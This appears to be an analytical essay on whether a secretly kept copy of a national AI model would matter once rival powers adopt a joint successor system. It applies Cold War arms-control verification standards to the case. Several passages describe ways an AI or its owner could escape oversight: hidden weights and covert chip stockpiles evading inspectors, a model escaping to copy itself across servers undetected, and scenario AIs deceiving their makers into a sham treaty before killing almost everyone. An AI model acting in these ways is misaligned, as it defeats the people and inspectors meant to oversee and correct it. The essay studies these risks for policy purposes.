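# Whether one hidden copy of a national AI model would matter against a stronger joint successor

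## The settlement, the hidden copy and the question

A joint successor is an AI system that rival powers design together to replace their separate national systems. The idea comes from speculation about a time when AI systems surpass people at most tasks and the state with the best one might be able to dominate the rest. Two rival powers might then prefer to build one system that serves them both rather than race or go to war. Each would have to give up its old model, and each would be tempted to keep a secret copy. That copy might start as one of the most capable systems in the world, then fall steadily behind as the successor improved. It is unclear how much its owner could still do with it by then, and whether that amount would shrink towards nothing or settle at a level that still matters.

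Few people have written about this question directly. Most of the relevant work covers related subjects such as secret AI programmes, arms control and conflict between AI systems, and applying it to a hidden copy takes some inference.

Diplomacy is far short of a joint system. In September 2026 the United States and China held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The follow-up described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) has the modest aims of sharing testing methods and opening a direct alert channel for serious incidents. The two presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed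 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though Washington had tightened its chip restrictions earlier that week.

### Why rivals might build one system

Suppose two states each have an AI system that speeds up its own improvement. The state that is behind fears that a lag of a few months will leave it defenceless, so it has reason to rush, steal or strike while it still can. The state that is ahead knows this and rushes too. Both skip safety checks, build weapons and risk a war that neither wants. A treaty that divided the gains could leave both better off, but somebody has to enforce it. Ordinary promises are hard to enforce here because each state's AI system would be its best tool for evading the treaty, and the other side cannot easily see what that system is doing.

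Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a way round this in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a short message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Dai began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, because the owners of the merged firm have to monitor managers whose interests differ from theirs.

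AI systems, Dai suggested, could merge without that lasting cost. The two would build a third system that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Write U_A and U_B for the scores that the two originals give to any possible outcome. The third system then tries to maximise

w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how the bargain divided the influence. (Dai added that the two would also have to blend their prior beliefs about the world, since systems with the same goals but different expectations would still choose differently.)

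A joint successor is attractive because each side can watch it being built and check once that it will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running, and tentatively concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. The message also covers minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. They could each adopt the common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to confirm the change, but Dai saw that this might fail to work when only two parties remained, because there would be no third party. Two rival superpowers are in much the same position, which seems a good reason for them to prefer a new system that both can watch being built.

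Dai returned to the idea in 2009 and compared it with another assumption then used in modelling bargaining between AIs, that such systems could learn each other's source code. The two approaches are closely related, because to prove its code to another system, an AI may have to rebuild itself from scratch while the other watches, and that takes much the same technology as building a third system together. The discussion that followed also produced a scheme for making the handover safe for both sides.

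Unlike a data centre, a trained AI model is information, so a power that hands it over still has it unless it also destroys every copy. Watching the successor's construction, however closely, does not show either side what the other has kept at home. Dai's 2008 message does not discuss this problem.

### Consensus-1

The best-known joint successor appears in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a month-by-month scenario of AI development. It has two endings, one in which the leading American company slows down and one in which it races. In the race ending, the United States comes to depend on Agent-5, a system that by mid-2028 far exceeds the best human minds in every field. China has DeepCent-2, which was only mildly superhuman at the start of that year. Each system persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying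 weapons, and by 2029 both countries have swarms of lethal drones, new long-range missiles and new interceptors.

A deal follows, on terms that the AI systems propose. A "consensus" successor, Consensus-1, will replace both systems and will be programmed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two systems jointly design Consensus-1 and the hardware it runs on.

Under international monitoring, America "ceremoniously replaces" all its chips running Agent-5 with the new model. The story has no matching scene in China, though the deal covers both countries' systems. It also doesn't cover what happened to the old models' files in backups or archives. It goes straight to the result, that Consensus-1 "has no rival".

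According to an explanatory box in *AI 2027*, designing the successor is impossible today but becomes the easy part once researchers know how to make a superintelligence follow a written specification, because they can then make one follow a treaty. Replacing the old systems is harder, because both sides have to confirm that the replacement is really happening on both sides. In the box's example, a government that defects when the replacement is 30% complete has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs treaty-compliant AI, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. The original systems therefore have to be removed. If each power kept its old system running beside the new one, it would still have the means to break the agreement, and the successor would be another competitor.

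The box's few lines on cheating come closest to addressing the hidden copy directly. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that either side could easily keep hidden data centres running AIs that violate the treaty. They argue that once most of a country's infrastructure runs on the new chips, that infrastructure will itself be bound to hunt the hidden data centres down, making cheating "an extremely risky idea". This argument addresses the risk of getting caught, but it doesn't estimate how much the hidden AIs would be worth to the cheater in the meantime. It also concerns data centres in operation, and a file sitting idle on a disk leaves much less to find.

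The story's dark turn limits its use as a guide. The deal is a sham, because both AI systems have goals their makers never intended, and the compromise they reach serves those goals. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone. No government in the story tries an old model against the new one. The question about hidden copies needs a more hopeful premise, in which the successor does serve both powers and one of the governments cheats.

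### What the cheat would be keeping

Modern AI systems are large artificial neural networks. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers in the network, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone who has the weights and the software to run them has the model. In *AI 2027*, the weights of the leading American system fill a file of several terabytes. That size is realistic, because a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. A two-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized portable drive and would take a little over half an hour to copy at a gigabyte a second.

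The weights do nothing until chips run them. Compute means the hardware and the running time on it, and a common unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. The amount of compute determines how many copies of a model can work at once, how fast each one thinks, and how many experiments the owner can run to improve the model. In mid-2027 of the scenario, the American company uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its current system and another 25% for experiments. China has stolen the weights of an earlier American model, Agent-2, and is using them, but it advances at only half the American company's pace, mainly because it is short of chips. The episode is invented, but a shortage of chips would slow real AI development too, and it would constrain a hidden copy more severely because the owner would have to hide the chips as well.

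The capability gap is the difference between what the successor and the hidden copy can do. It has no agreed unit. One rough measure is time, as in "two months behind". Another is the effect on research speed. At one point in the scenario, the Chinese systems multiply the speed of AI progress by 10 and the American ones by 25. Officials in the story worry that a six-month lead could be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberwarfare, though they have no test to base this on.

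A hidden copy of Agent-5 would be far behind a mature Consensus-1 but would still outclass every human expert. The scenario gives no figure for how far Consensus-1 surpasses its parents on the day of the handover, and the first version could plausibly be little better than the stronger of the two. The hidden copy might therefore be nearly as capable as Consensus-1 in the first week, even if it is outdated after several years.

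A hidden copy of a model differs in several ways from a hidden warhead, which is what people tend to picture when they think about secret weapons. Each additional warhead needs its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is slow and expensive to produce, whereas a second copy of a model costs only the price of a disk and is exactly as good as the original. Warheads also age. Many designs use tritium, a form of hydrogen that loses half its quantity about every twelve years, so their owners have to keep replenishing it. A disk can fail too, but its owner can copy the file to a new one beforehand and lose nothing. However, a warhead carries its destructive power inside it, while a model's power depends mostly on the chips and electricity that run it and the machines or people it can reach once it is running.

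### Three cases

For that reason "a hidden copy" covers situations that have little in common beyond the file.

In the mildest case, a government has stored weights but no dedicated chips. The drive sits in a safe and needs no power or staff, and perhaps a handful of people know it exists. The model can't do anything until its owner finds chips to run it on. That may be hard if the settlement resembles the one in *AI 2027*, where the new system comes with new hardware and takes over most of the country's computing. The owner would have to build or divert chips while the successor was well placed to notice.

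A covert project has chips, electricity and engineers as well as the model's weights. Its staff can train the old model further or use it for research, so the model could improve after the handover. Everything that makes the project more useful also makes it larger and harder to conceal, and it is uncertain how many chips a state could hide.

A hidden copy could also be already running when the successor takes over, on a covert project's machines or elsewhere. Early in the scenario, the safety team finds that Agent-2, if it somehow escaped, might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, all without human help. It is unclear how long it could keep this up. A running copy has no start-up delay, and it may have access to computer networks that it gained before the successor existed. But it consumes power, and it leaves traces whenever it acts.

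A single file can pass through all these conditions, from the safe to the secret data centre to active use, and its value depends heavily on how long each step takes. But evidence about one condition is often of little use in judging another. The warning that a successor would hunt down hidden data centres is a serious objection to a covert project but hardly applies to a drive in a safe.

All three cases assume that no inspection can rule out every copy. Inspectors can destroy the copies they find, but they cannot tell from this how many remain. Somebody could have made another in half an hour, years before the agreement, without changing the original. Better inspection may make a large secret programme hard to sustain, but it is difficult to see how it could prove that a small file exists nowhere in a large country. If that is right, neither side could ever know that an agreement was in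 force if it treated any surviving copy as fatal. The rivals could accept a joint successor only if they could tolerate the possibility of a copy, and that depends on what the copy would allow its owner to do.

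## What counted as militarily significant cheating in the Cold War

American officials lived with much the same uncertainty during the Cold War. Their satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos, but nobody could show that the Soviet Union had no spare missiles in sheds or railway tunnels. The two governments signed treaties anyway. American officials could accept this because they came to ask whether the Soviet Union could cheat on a scale that mattered, and whether they would find out early enough to respond, rather than whether it might cheat at all. A militarily significant violation is one large enough to change what either side could achieve by force or threat.

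This leaves a lot of room for argument about how large is large enough. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in the preface to a 1985 book on verification that governments argued over the question internally as well as with one another. The answers depended on the weapon and the size of the arsenals, and the reasons why are more useful for judging a hidden AI model than any single number.

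### "Adequate" verification under SALT II

The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, would have capped their long-range missiles and bombers. The United States had its own means of checking Soviet compliance, chiefly satellites and electronic listening posts, which diplomats call national technical means. Specialists asked whether verification was "adequate" and graded their confidence in five steps from high to very low, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), which cited Defense Secretary Harold Brown's Senate testimony of July 1979. They avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty that nobody could provide.

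According to the CIA's *SALT II*, verification had to be good enough to protect the substance of the treaty and the United States, not to win technical legal points. The worst case was a secret Soviet effort to develop weapons, new or old, and suddenly deploy them in strategically significant numbers. Arms controllers call this breakout, a move from a concealed or permitted base to a usable advantage before others can respond. American intelligence also had to detect less drastic behaviour that would show an intention to abandon the limits, and give timely warning of it.

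According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, the Carter administration conceded to critics of SALT II that some cheating might escape notice, but said that any violation large enough to alter the nuclear balance would be detected in time for an appropriate response. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, similarly argued in Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (1979) that American surveillance was ample to detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence warned, however, that reconnaissance could not provide absolute certainty and had sometimes led to underestimates of how fast the Soviet Union was deploying weapons.

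### Nitze's test

The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification instead. Paul Nitze gave the best-known definition. He led the American delegation when talks on intermediate-range missiles began in 1981 and later advised President Reagan on arms control. Those talks produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

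Nitze gave the definition at the Senate hearings on the treaty. If the other side went beyond the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to be able to detect it in time to respond effectively and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes the passage from a Senate report. (David Hafemeister, a physicist, had worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.)

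A treaty can fail any of the definition's several requirements. The definition covers only militarily significant violations, so somebody has to decide which violations qualify. Detection has to come early enough for the response to be ready in time. If the United States needs a year to build and deploy a counter, it needs at least a year's notice before the hidden force becomes usable. The response also has to deprive the violator of what it gained, which a diplomatic protest can fail to do even if it goes out within hours.

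Nitze gave no formula, but one can write the timing as

d + r < b

where d is the time from the start of the violation to its detection, r is the time from detection to a working response, and b is the time the violator needs before the violation pays off. Suppose a secret missile force takes 24 months to become usable and the other side needs nine months to counter it. Detection after 12 months passes the test with three months to spare. Detection after 18 months fails it, even though the inspectors did find the missiles.

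On paper, this standard was close to what the Carter administration had promised. Both standards allowed for small undetected violations and tied detection to a timely response. Nitze's wording is stricter in one respect, because it states what the response has to accomplish. The bigger change was that the INF Treaty let American inspectors count missiles at declared Soviet sites, watch their destruction and come back at short notice, whereas earlier treaties had relied on watching from outside. Thirty inspectors could live for 13 years beside the Votkinsk plant, where the Soviet Union had made its main intermediate-range missile.

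Secretary of State James Baker extended Nitze's definition in 1992, during the Senate hearings on START, the first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. He said verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. This brought the standard somewhat closer to the view of critics who held that every violation matters, but it did not change Nitze's main clause.

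### The SS-20s that might have been hidden

The SS-20, the missile from Votkinsk, carried three warheads, moved by road and could reach Western Europe from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union declared that it had 650 of them, and American agencies disagreed about whether to believe that number.

The disagreement predated the treaty. A January 1987 National Intelligence Council paper, since published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, estimated that the Soviet Union had between about 175 and 525 SS-20s in storage. The higher figures would mean that some were stored at places American intelligence had not identified, which the paper called "a real possibility". The range reflects American uncertainty more than a count of suspected violations, because the paper predates the Soviet declaration and a missile in storage is not necessarily an undeclared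 one.

By February 1988 the dispute over the number of Soviet missiles was public. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), a file of documents and press cuttings, includes a New York City Tribune report on the competing estimates. The CIA and the State Department had previously estimated 550 to 600 missiles, fewer than the Soviet Union then admitted to having, and had raised their figure to 700. A draft of the national estimate, which pooled the views of several agencies, put the total at 950. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought there were at least 1,000. The newspaper's unnamed sources also said the agency's director had been pressed to lower its estimate and had resisted.

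Subtracting the declared 650 gives the size of the hidden force that each estimate implied.

| Estimate | SS-20s in total | Undeclared missiles implied | Warheads they could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department | 700 | 50 | 150 |
| Draft national estimate | 950 | 300 | 900 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1,000 to 1,200 | 350 to 550 | 1,050 to 1,650 |

These numbers were large for a treaty that set the limit at zero. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, used the figure of 300 at the hearings and suggested that somebody had "cooked" the books. By Hafemeister's count, the United States gave up 856 warheads under the treaty. If the draft estimate was right, the Soviet Union could have secretly kept about as many.

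In a December 1987 speech reprinted in the CIA file, Nitze said that only inspections anywhere, at any time, with no right of refusal would offer any hope of ruling out a secret Soviet missile force. The United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American soil. But Soviet crews could not test hidden missiles, train with them or run the bases they need without American intelligence noticing. Nitze argued that without these activities the force could not remain militarily significant. At the January hearing, Belcher reported, Nitze said that the Soviet Union could maintain a significant secret force only "at great cost and risk". Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci made the same point about untested missiles, which raises the separate question of how quickly hidden weapons age.

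The treaty could therefore pass Nitze's test even if inspectors never found a hidden missile, as long as they noticed the activity needed to make one usable. Stored model weights are comparable to the hidden missile, and the chips needed to run them are comparable to that activity.

American intelligence was less confident than Nitze about noticing such activity. The 1987 paper in the State Department volume considered a more ambitious ban on all ballistic missiles, which Reagan had proposed to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. It gave low or very low confidence of detecting missiles stored at undeclared places, even with fairly comprehensive inspection. The Soviet Union could stockpile up to several hundred without much risk. If it kept a force dispersed and at low readiness, the signs might be "quite subtle". It might also disguise some missile tests as permitted space launches. According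 to the paper, American analysts had spent years trying and failing to establish whether about 50 SS-16s, an older type of missile, were at Plesetsk, a test range they watched closely.

If detection was this uncertain, the case for the treaty needed other support, and some came from the weapons the treaty did not cover. The Soviet Union would still have its long-range missiles. One newspaper critic complained that it could retarget some of its intercontinental SS-25s at the places the SS-20s had covered. Nitze accepted in testimony that the treaty did not prevent this, though it would waste expensive weapons.

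The critic meant this as a reason to reject the treaty, but it also weakens the complaint about hidden SS-20s. If permitted missiles could already destroy the same airfields and ports, several hundred secret missiles would add little to what the Soviet Union could do to Western Europe. Hidden SS-20s also could not have destroyed all of NATO's nuclear forces. NATO would keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe, some of which could reach deep into the Soviet Union, and the United States had its own long-range forces.

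This defence implies that the treaty changed less than its supporters claimed. If a hidden force adds little because other missiles cover its targets, then removing missiles of that class also subtracts little. Officials could reply that the SS-20s had frightened European governments for political reasons beyond target coverage, and that a secret missile frightens nobody until its owner reveals it. That seems right, but it is a political argument rather than a military one.

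The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 654 SS-20s, close to the number it had declared. No large hidden force has come to light since.

### The SS-23s that really were undeclared

A smaller undeclared force did exist, and American inspectors did not find it. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its SS-23 missiles, a shorter-range type that the treaty also banned. The United States had not known East Germany had any. The Soviet Union had supplied 72 SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria and declared none of them. None of the three countries had signed the treaty, and the Soviet Union maintained that it had transferred them before the treaty took effect.

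The US government concluded in 1991 that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty's rules on elimination. But Hafemeister points out that American negotiators had never asked about missiles held by allies, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned and operated jointly with the United States.

Verification failed to detect the 72 undeclared SS-23s before the November 1989 deadline for destroying such missiles, and one of the countries that owned them broke the news. Yet this had little effect on policy. The administration pressed the three governments to destroy the missiles but told the Senate that it would not delay START because of them. The 72 missiles equaled about 4% of the 1,846 missiles the Soviet Union had by then eliminated under the treaty, but 30% of the 239 SS-23s it had declared and destroyed,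 so how serious the breach looks depends on the comparison. The Soviet Union was losing control of the countries that held the missiles by 1990, which was a better reason for calm than either percentage.

Officials seldom made these comparisons explicit. When the Senate approved START in 1992, it required the president to weigh the military significance of Soviet violations of several treaties against that of Soviet compliance. According to Hafemeister, who helped devise the requirement, the resulting 1993 report spent 11 pages on violations and a little over one on the net assessment. Its title no longer included the words "military significance". The report listed six violations of the INF Treaty, such as moving missiles on their launchers without following the rules and parking some just outside an elimination site. Hafemeister judges all six insignificant and attributes most of them to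 sloppiness.

Experts had no agreed way to measure military significance, so they could continue to disagree about the same violation. For example, the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in breach of a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Hafemeister considered this a clear violation but not a militarily significant one, because the radar would not have helped to shoot down American missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* ranked it among the most serious examples of militarily significant violations.

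The treaty's later history raises a problem with the other half of Nitze's test. On-site inspection ended in May 2001 under the treaty's terms, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), and the United States learned of a new Russian violation only after 2010. The violation involved a new ground-launched cruise missile, not one left over from the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes American officials still weighing military responses after a policy review in 2017. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. In the notation above, r was a matter of years, and the United States spent most of that time deciding what to do.

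### One ton of chemical agent

When senators considered the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making or keeping chemical weapons, they had to apply the test to weapons much easier to hide than missiles. In the Congressional Record (1996), a senator who supported the convention reminded colleagues that they could count silos, submarines and bombers, but would have less certainty under the new treaty. The senator proposed to judge it by the familiar standard that the United States should detect any militarily significant illegal activity and respond before it damaged national security.

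Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted a numerical threshold for militarily significant cheating, which would stop officials from discovering a violation and then declaring it too small to count. A condition before the Senate in 1997 set the threshold at the production of one ton of chemical agent. But a supporter of the convention cited testimony in the Congressional Record from the intelligence agencies that small quantities would be very difficult to detect. The agencies had high confidence only in detecting what mattered most, an attempt to turn illegal production into a significant capability on the battlefield.

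One side was measuring the quantity of agent and the other the ability to use it in battle. To become a battlefield capability, a ton of agent in drums needs shells or bombs to carry it and soldiers trained to operate around it, and both are easier to observe than the drums. A low threshold can also make the test impossible to pass. Another senator, in the Congressional Record, wanted a "high degree of confidence" in detecting significant violations. By that standard, if one ton counts as significant and the agencies cannot promise to find one ton, no inspection system is good enough and the Senate has to reject the treaty. The Senate dropped the condition and approved the convention in April 1997.

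The United States was going to destroy its own chemical weapons whatever the Senate decided, under a law Reagan signed in 1985. A senator explained in the Congressional Record that the military no longer found the weapons useful, that they were expensive to maintain, and that the country had all the other means it needed to deter or respond to a chemical attack. A cheater with a secret ton would therefore be the only side with chemical weapons, but would still face the rest of the American armed forces. The weapons a country keeps to counter a cheater don't have to be the same kind as the ones it gives up.

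### The 2010 judgement on New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The Pentagon believed Russia could gain nothing of military importance by exceeding this limit. Fox News reported that James Miller, a senior Pentagon policy official, told senators in July 2010 that the United States would keep a "diverse triad" of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so Russian cheating would have little effect on the American ability to strike back after an attack. According to The Washington Times (2010), a State Department report of 12 July called Russia's potential benefits from cheating or breakout "questionable".

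American missile submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and therefore to destroy. Once Russia has enough warheads to attack the silos, airfields and ports that it can locate, additional ones have little left to hit. An extra 100 or 200 Russian warheads would therefore make a first strike bigger without making it any safer for Russia, because the surviving submarines could still retaliate.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates also addressed how the United States could respond, in a letter of 30 July to Senator John McCain. He wrote that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating". If it exceeded the limits, the Pentagon could put submarines and bombers on higher alert and load them with extra warheads, according to Fox News (2015). The launchers and spare warheads already existed, which makes r short in Nitze's test, so the treaty would still pass if American intelligence were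 slower to detect a violation. The standard had hardly changed since 1988. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Threat Assessment Brief*, which made the case for the treaty, still described the aim as detecting any militarily significant violation before it jeopardised security.

McCain had asked at the July hearing, "Why have a treaty?" (Associated Press, 2010). If even large-scale cheating changes nothing, it is hard to see what the limit achieves. Gates's answer was partly political, since cheating could endanger the treaty and future cooperation. There is also a military answer. The judgement covered what Russia could gain by exceeding the limit while the United States kept its forces and its ability to add to them, not what would happen if both sides built without restraint for twenty years.

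The Pentagon's test also tolerated a lot of cheating. If a violation matters only when it would stop the United States from retaliating, almost no violation can be significant, because a few surviving submarines are enough to retaliate. Some American strategists have also wanted a choice of limited responses or the confidence of allies, and by those standards extra Russian warheads might matter sooner. But nothing that happened under New START seriously tested whether the choice of standard made a difference. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and later American reports found no large-scale activity above the limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Their most serious allegation was that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The treaty expired in February 2026.

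### Why the threshold falls as arsenals shrink

All these reassuring judgements came from a country that kept a large arsenal. In 1960, Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who became President Kennedy's science adviser a year later, explained why they would not hold if countries kept very few weapons.

Wiesner started from the problem that inspectors using only physical evidence of past production might misjudge how many nuclear weapons a country had made by 50 to 500 large weapons. Disarmament plans of the mid-1950s had called for eliminating nuclear weapons altogether, but Western governments withdrew theirs in 1955 as some American experts came to fear that nobody could solve the problem of hidden stockpiles. Wiesner thought this a tragedy. He proposed that each side keep a protected missile force large enough that any stockpile the other could plausibly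 hide would not overcome it.

The arithmetic favours the defender if its missiles are well protected. Suppose a warhead has an even chance of destroying the launcher it is aimed at. Then n warheads aimed at the same launcher destroy it with probability

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

which is 50% for one warhead, 75% for two, 87.5% for three and about 94% for four. Each extra warhead buys less than the one before. Using less accurate missiles, Wiesner estimated that an attacker would need 1,000 of them to have a 90% chance of cutting a force of 200 hardened missiles down to 10. Even a cheater who had hidden 500 weapons, at the top of the range of error, and had a missile for each would have only half of what that attack required. (Wiesner warned that such results are very sensitive to missile accuracy, which is difficult to know.)

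The size of the force the honest side needs therefore depends on how much the other side could hide, so better inspection allows smaller forces. Doubt about a few secret missiles matters less under an agreement that leaves large missile forces in place than under one that outlaws missiles altogether. Wiesner suggested starting with between 100 and 400 large weapons on each side and reducing that number as confidence in the inspectors grew.

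Suppose one side hides ten warheads under each of three possible treaties, which leave each side with 5,000 declared warheads, 100 or none. Assume that every declared warhead sits on its own protected launcher, that the cheater fires everything it has, and that each shot has an even chance of success. The ten hidden warheads give the cheater a second shot at ten of the launchers.

| Declared warheads on each side | Hidden ten as a share of the declared force | Victim's expected survivors without the hidden ten | Victim's expected survivors with them |
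|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 2,500 | 2,497.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 50 | 47.5 |
| None | No declared force to compare | 0 | 0 |

In the first two cases, the ten hidden warheads destroy an average of two and a half extra launchers. At 5,000 warheads, that is 0.1% of the force that would otherwise have survived, far below the error in any estimate of missile accuracy. At 100, it is 5%, which a military planner would notice, although the victim still has more than 47 warheads to retaliate with. At zero, the cheater has the only nuclear weapons and can threaten ten cities, and the victim can't retaliate with nuclear weapons until it builds or recovers one.

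The middle row depends heavily on the assumption that the launchers are separate and protected. If the 100 warheads sat at ten airfields and ports, ten accurate hidden warheads might destroy most of them. The 1987 intelligence paper in the State Department volume raised this concern in its study of a world without ballistic missiles. Bombers on the ground, submarines in port and the command centres that would have to order a response would all be inviting targets for a fast missile. The paper measured significance by working out which targets a secret force might attack and how many weapons that would take. For planning purposes, it treated as prudent the assumption that the Soviet Union might hide 100 to 200 road-mobile launchers or about 50 rail-mobile ones. With ten warheads on each rail-mobile missile, as the paper assumed, 50 launchers would carry 500 warheads.

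Critics of New START similarly argued that verification becomes more important as arsenals shrink. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* quotes John Bolton, a former under secretary of state for arms control, on this point, and objects that even the stronger checks of the original START were meant for a treaty that allowed 6,000 warheads. This is consistent with what the Pentagon told the Senate. The United States could disregard a modest excess when the limit was 1,550 warheads and it had submarines at sea, but not if the limit had been 50.

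A total ban makes violations easier for inspectors to recognize, because any missile they see is illegal. Under a limit of 100 missiles, they have to count, and a missile on the road may be legal. The 1987 paper acknowledged this advantage. But a ban doesn't make missiles easier to find, and the same paper expected low confidence in finding stored ones under a complete ban. A much smaller amount of cheating therefore matters under a ban, while inspectors become only somewhat better at finding a small hidden force.

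Wiesner also considered how quickly the honest side could recover. In the early stages of disarmament, surplus weapons might go into depots under international supervision instead of being destroyed, so their owners could take them back if the agreement collapsed. A nuclear depot could serve the same purpose later if another country suddenly revealed a hidden stockpile. The cheater's monopoly would then last only as long as it took to open the depot, so ten hidden warheads against none would be less dangerous than the table suggests.

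### Applying the test to a hidden model

A violation's significance therefore depends not only on the cheater but also on what the honest side keeps and how fast it can use it. Applying this to a joint successor means inferring from weapons to software, and the result depends on which systems are counted. If only national AI systems count, the settlement is like the world of zero warheads, because each power has agreed to destroy its own model and a cheater would have the only one left. If the successor counts too, the settlement looks more like the world of 5,000, because the honest power still has the help of a system far stronger than the hidden copy.

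The second reading seems more natural, but it depends on the successor's rules, even when the capability gap is the same. If the treaty lets the successor defend either power against the other without asking permission, the honest power keeps a response that the cheater cannot remove, something like the American submarine force. If the successor may act against one of its two owners only when both governments agree, the cheater can refuse, and its rival is left with whatever it can do without advanced AI.

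Hidden missiles need crews, bases and months of preparation, so b in Nitze's inequality is long and a slow response may still be good enough. A hidden copy that is already running could start a cyberattack at once, so detection and response would both have to be very fast, or the successor would have to make the attack fail even with no warning. If the weights are only stored in a safe, b includes the time needed to find chips and start the model, which gives the honest side longer to detect the copy and respond. Since the owner's chips limit how many copies can run, an inspector would learn more from estimating hidden compute than from counting hidden files.

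Wiesner's depots might also have a counterpart. The two powers could seal copies of both old models under joint guard and return them if either side broke the agreement. The honest power would get its model back quickly, provided it had kept enough chips. But each sealed copy would be another file that someone could steal.

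## The view that a hidden copy soon becomes negligible

The most reassuring answer is that the copy would stop mattering fairly soon. The successor would be more capable than the old model and would run on far more chips. It could search for places where the copy might be running and prepare for attacks the old model could carry out. Nobody seems to have made this whole case about a hidden copy, but people writing about secret AI projects and competition between AI systems have made most of the individual arguments.

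### The successor's advantages

The successor could study the hidden copy unusually closely. In the merger Dai proposed, the two original systems give the new one all their information, presumably including their own weights. The successor could then run the old model thousands of times on isolated machines, ask it to break into a bank or conceal a data centre, and see what it tried. The copy's owner could make these tests less useful by training the copy further, but that would require hidden chips.

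The two sides' hardware would be very unequal. The best-known figures come from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. In one branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project on about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The whole world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research.

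Hiding half a million is not far-fetched. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. (Smugglers only had to get these chips past American export controls. A treaty cheater would have to keep them from inspectors at home, for years.)

Suppose the hidden copy has 500,000 H100-equivalents and the successor has 200 million. The copy's compute is then

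500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.25%

of the successor's. If the larger stock doubles every year and the smaller one stays the same, the percentage halves every year.

| Years after the handover | Successor's H100-equivalents | Hidden copy's H100-equivalents | Hidden copy's compute relative to the successor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 400 million | 500,000 | 0.125% |
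| 3 | 1.6 billion | 500,000 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 6.4 billion | 500,000 | 0.008% |

Five years of doubling means 32 times as many chips, with the factories and power stations to match, so the growth assumed in the last row is optimistic. But the hidden stock might also shrink. One participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If half the hidden chips had failed by then and the owner could not replace them, the final figure would be 0.004%. Even without growth, the successor starts with 400 times as much compute as the hidden copy.

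Most chips are also easy to find. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, write that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

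The missing 1.5% is clearly large enough to contain a covert project. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, it comes to three million, six times as many as the scenario's covert project uses, though many different owners would presumably hold them and a lot would be lost or broken rather than hidden. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the scenario's team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

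The search probably gets easier with time, because a working project keeps drawing power, replacing parts and employing people who might talk. *AI 2040* describes inspectors getting reliable lie detectors in the late 2030s, and predicts that these and better monitoring will bring high confidence by 2040 that no covert project exists. Inspectors would only need to find the project's chips, though lie detectors might even reveal a drive in a safe if the right person were questioned.

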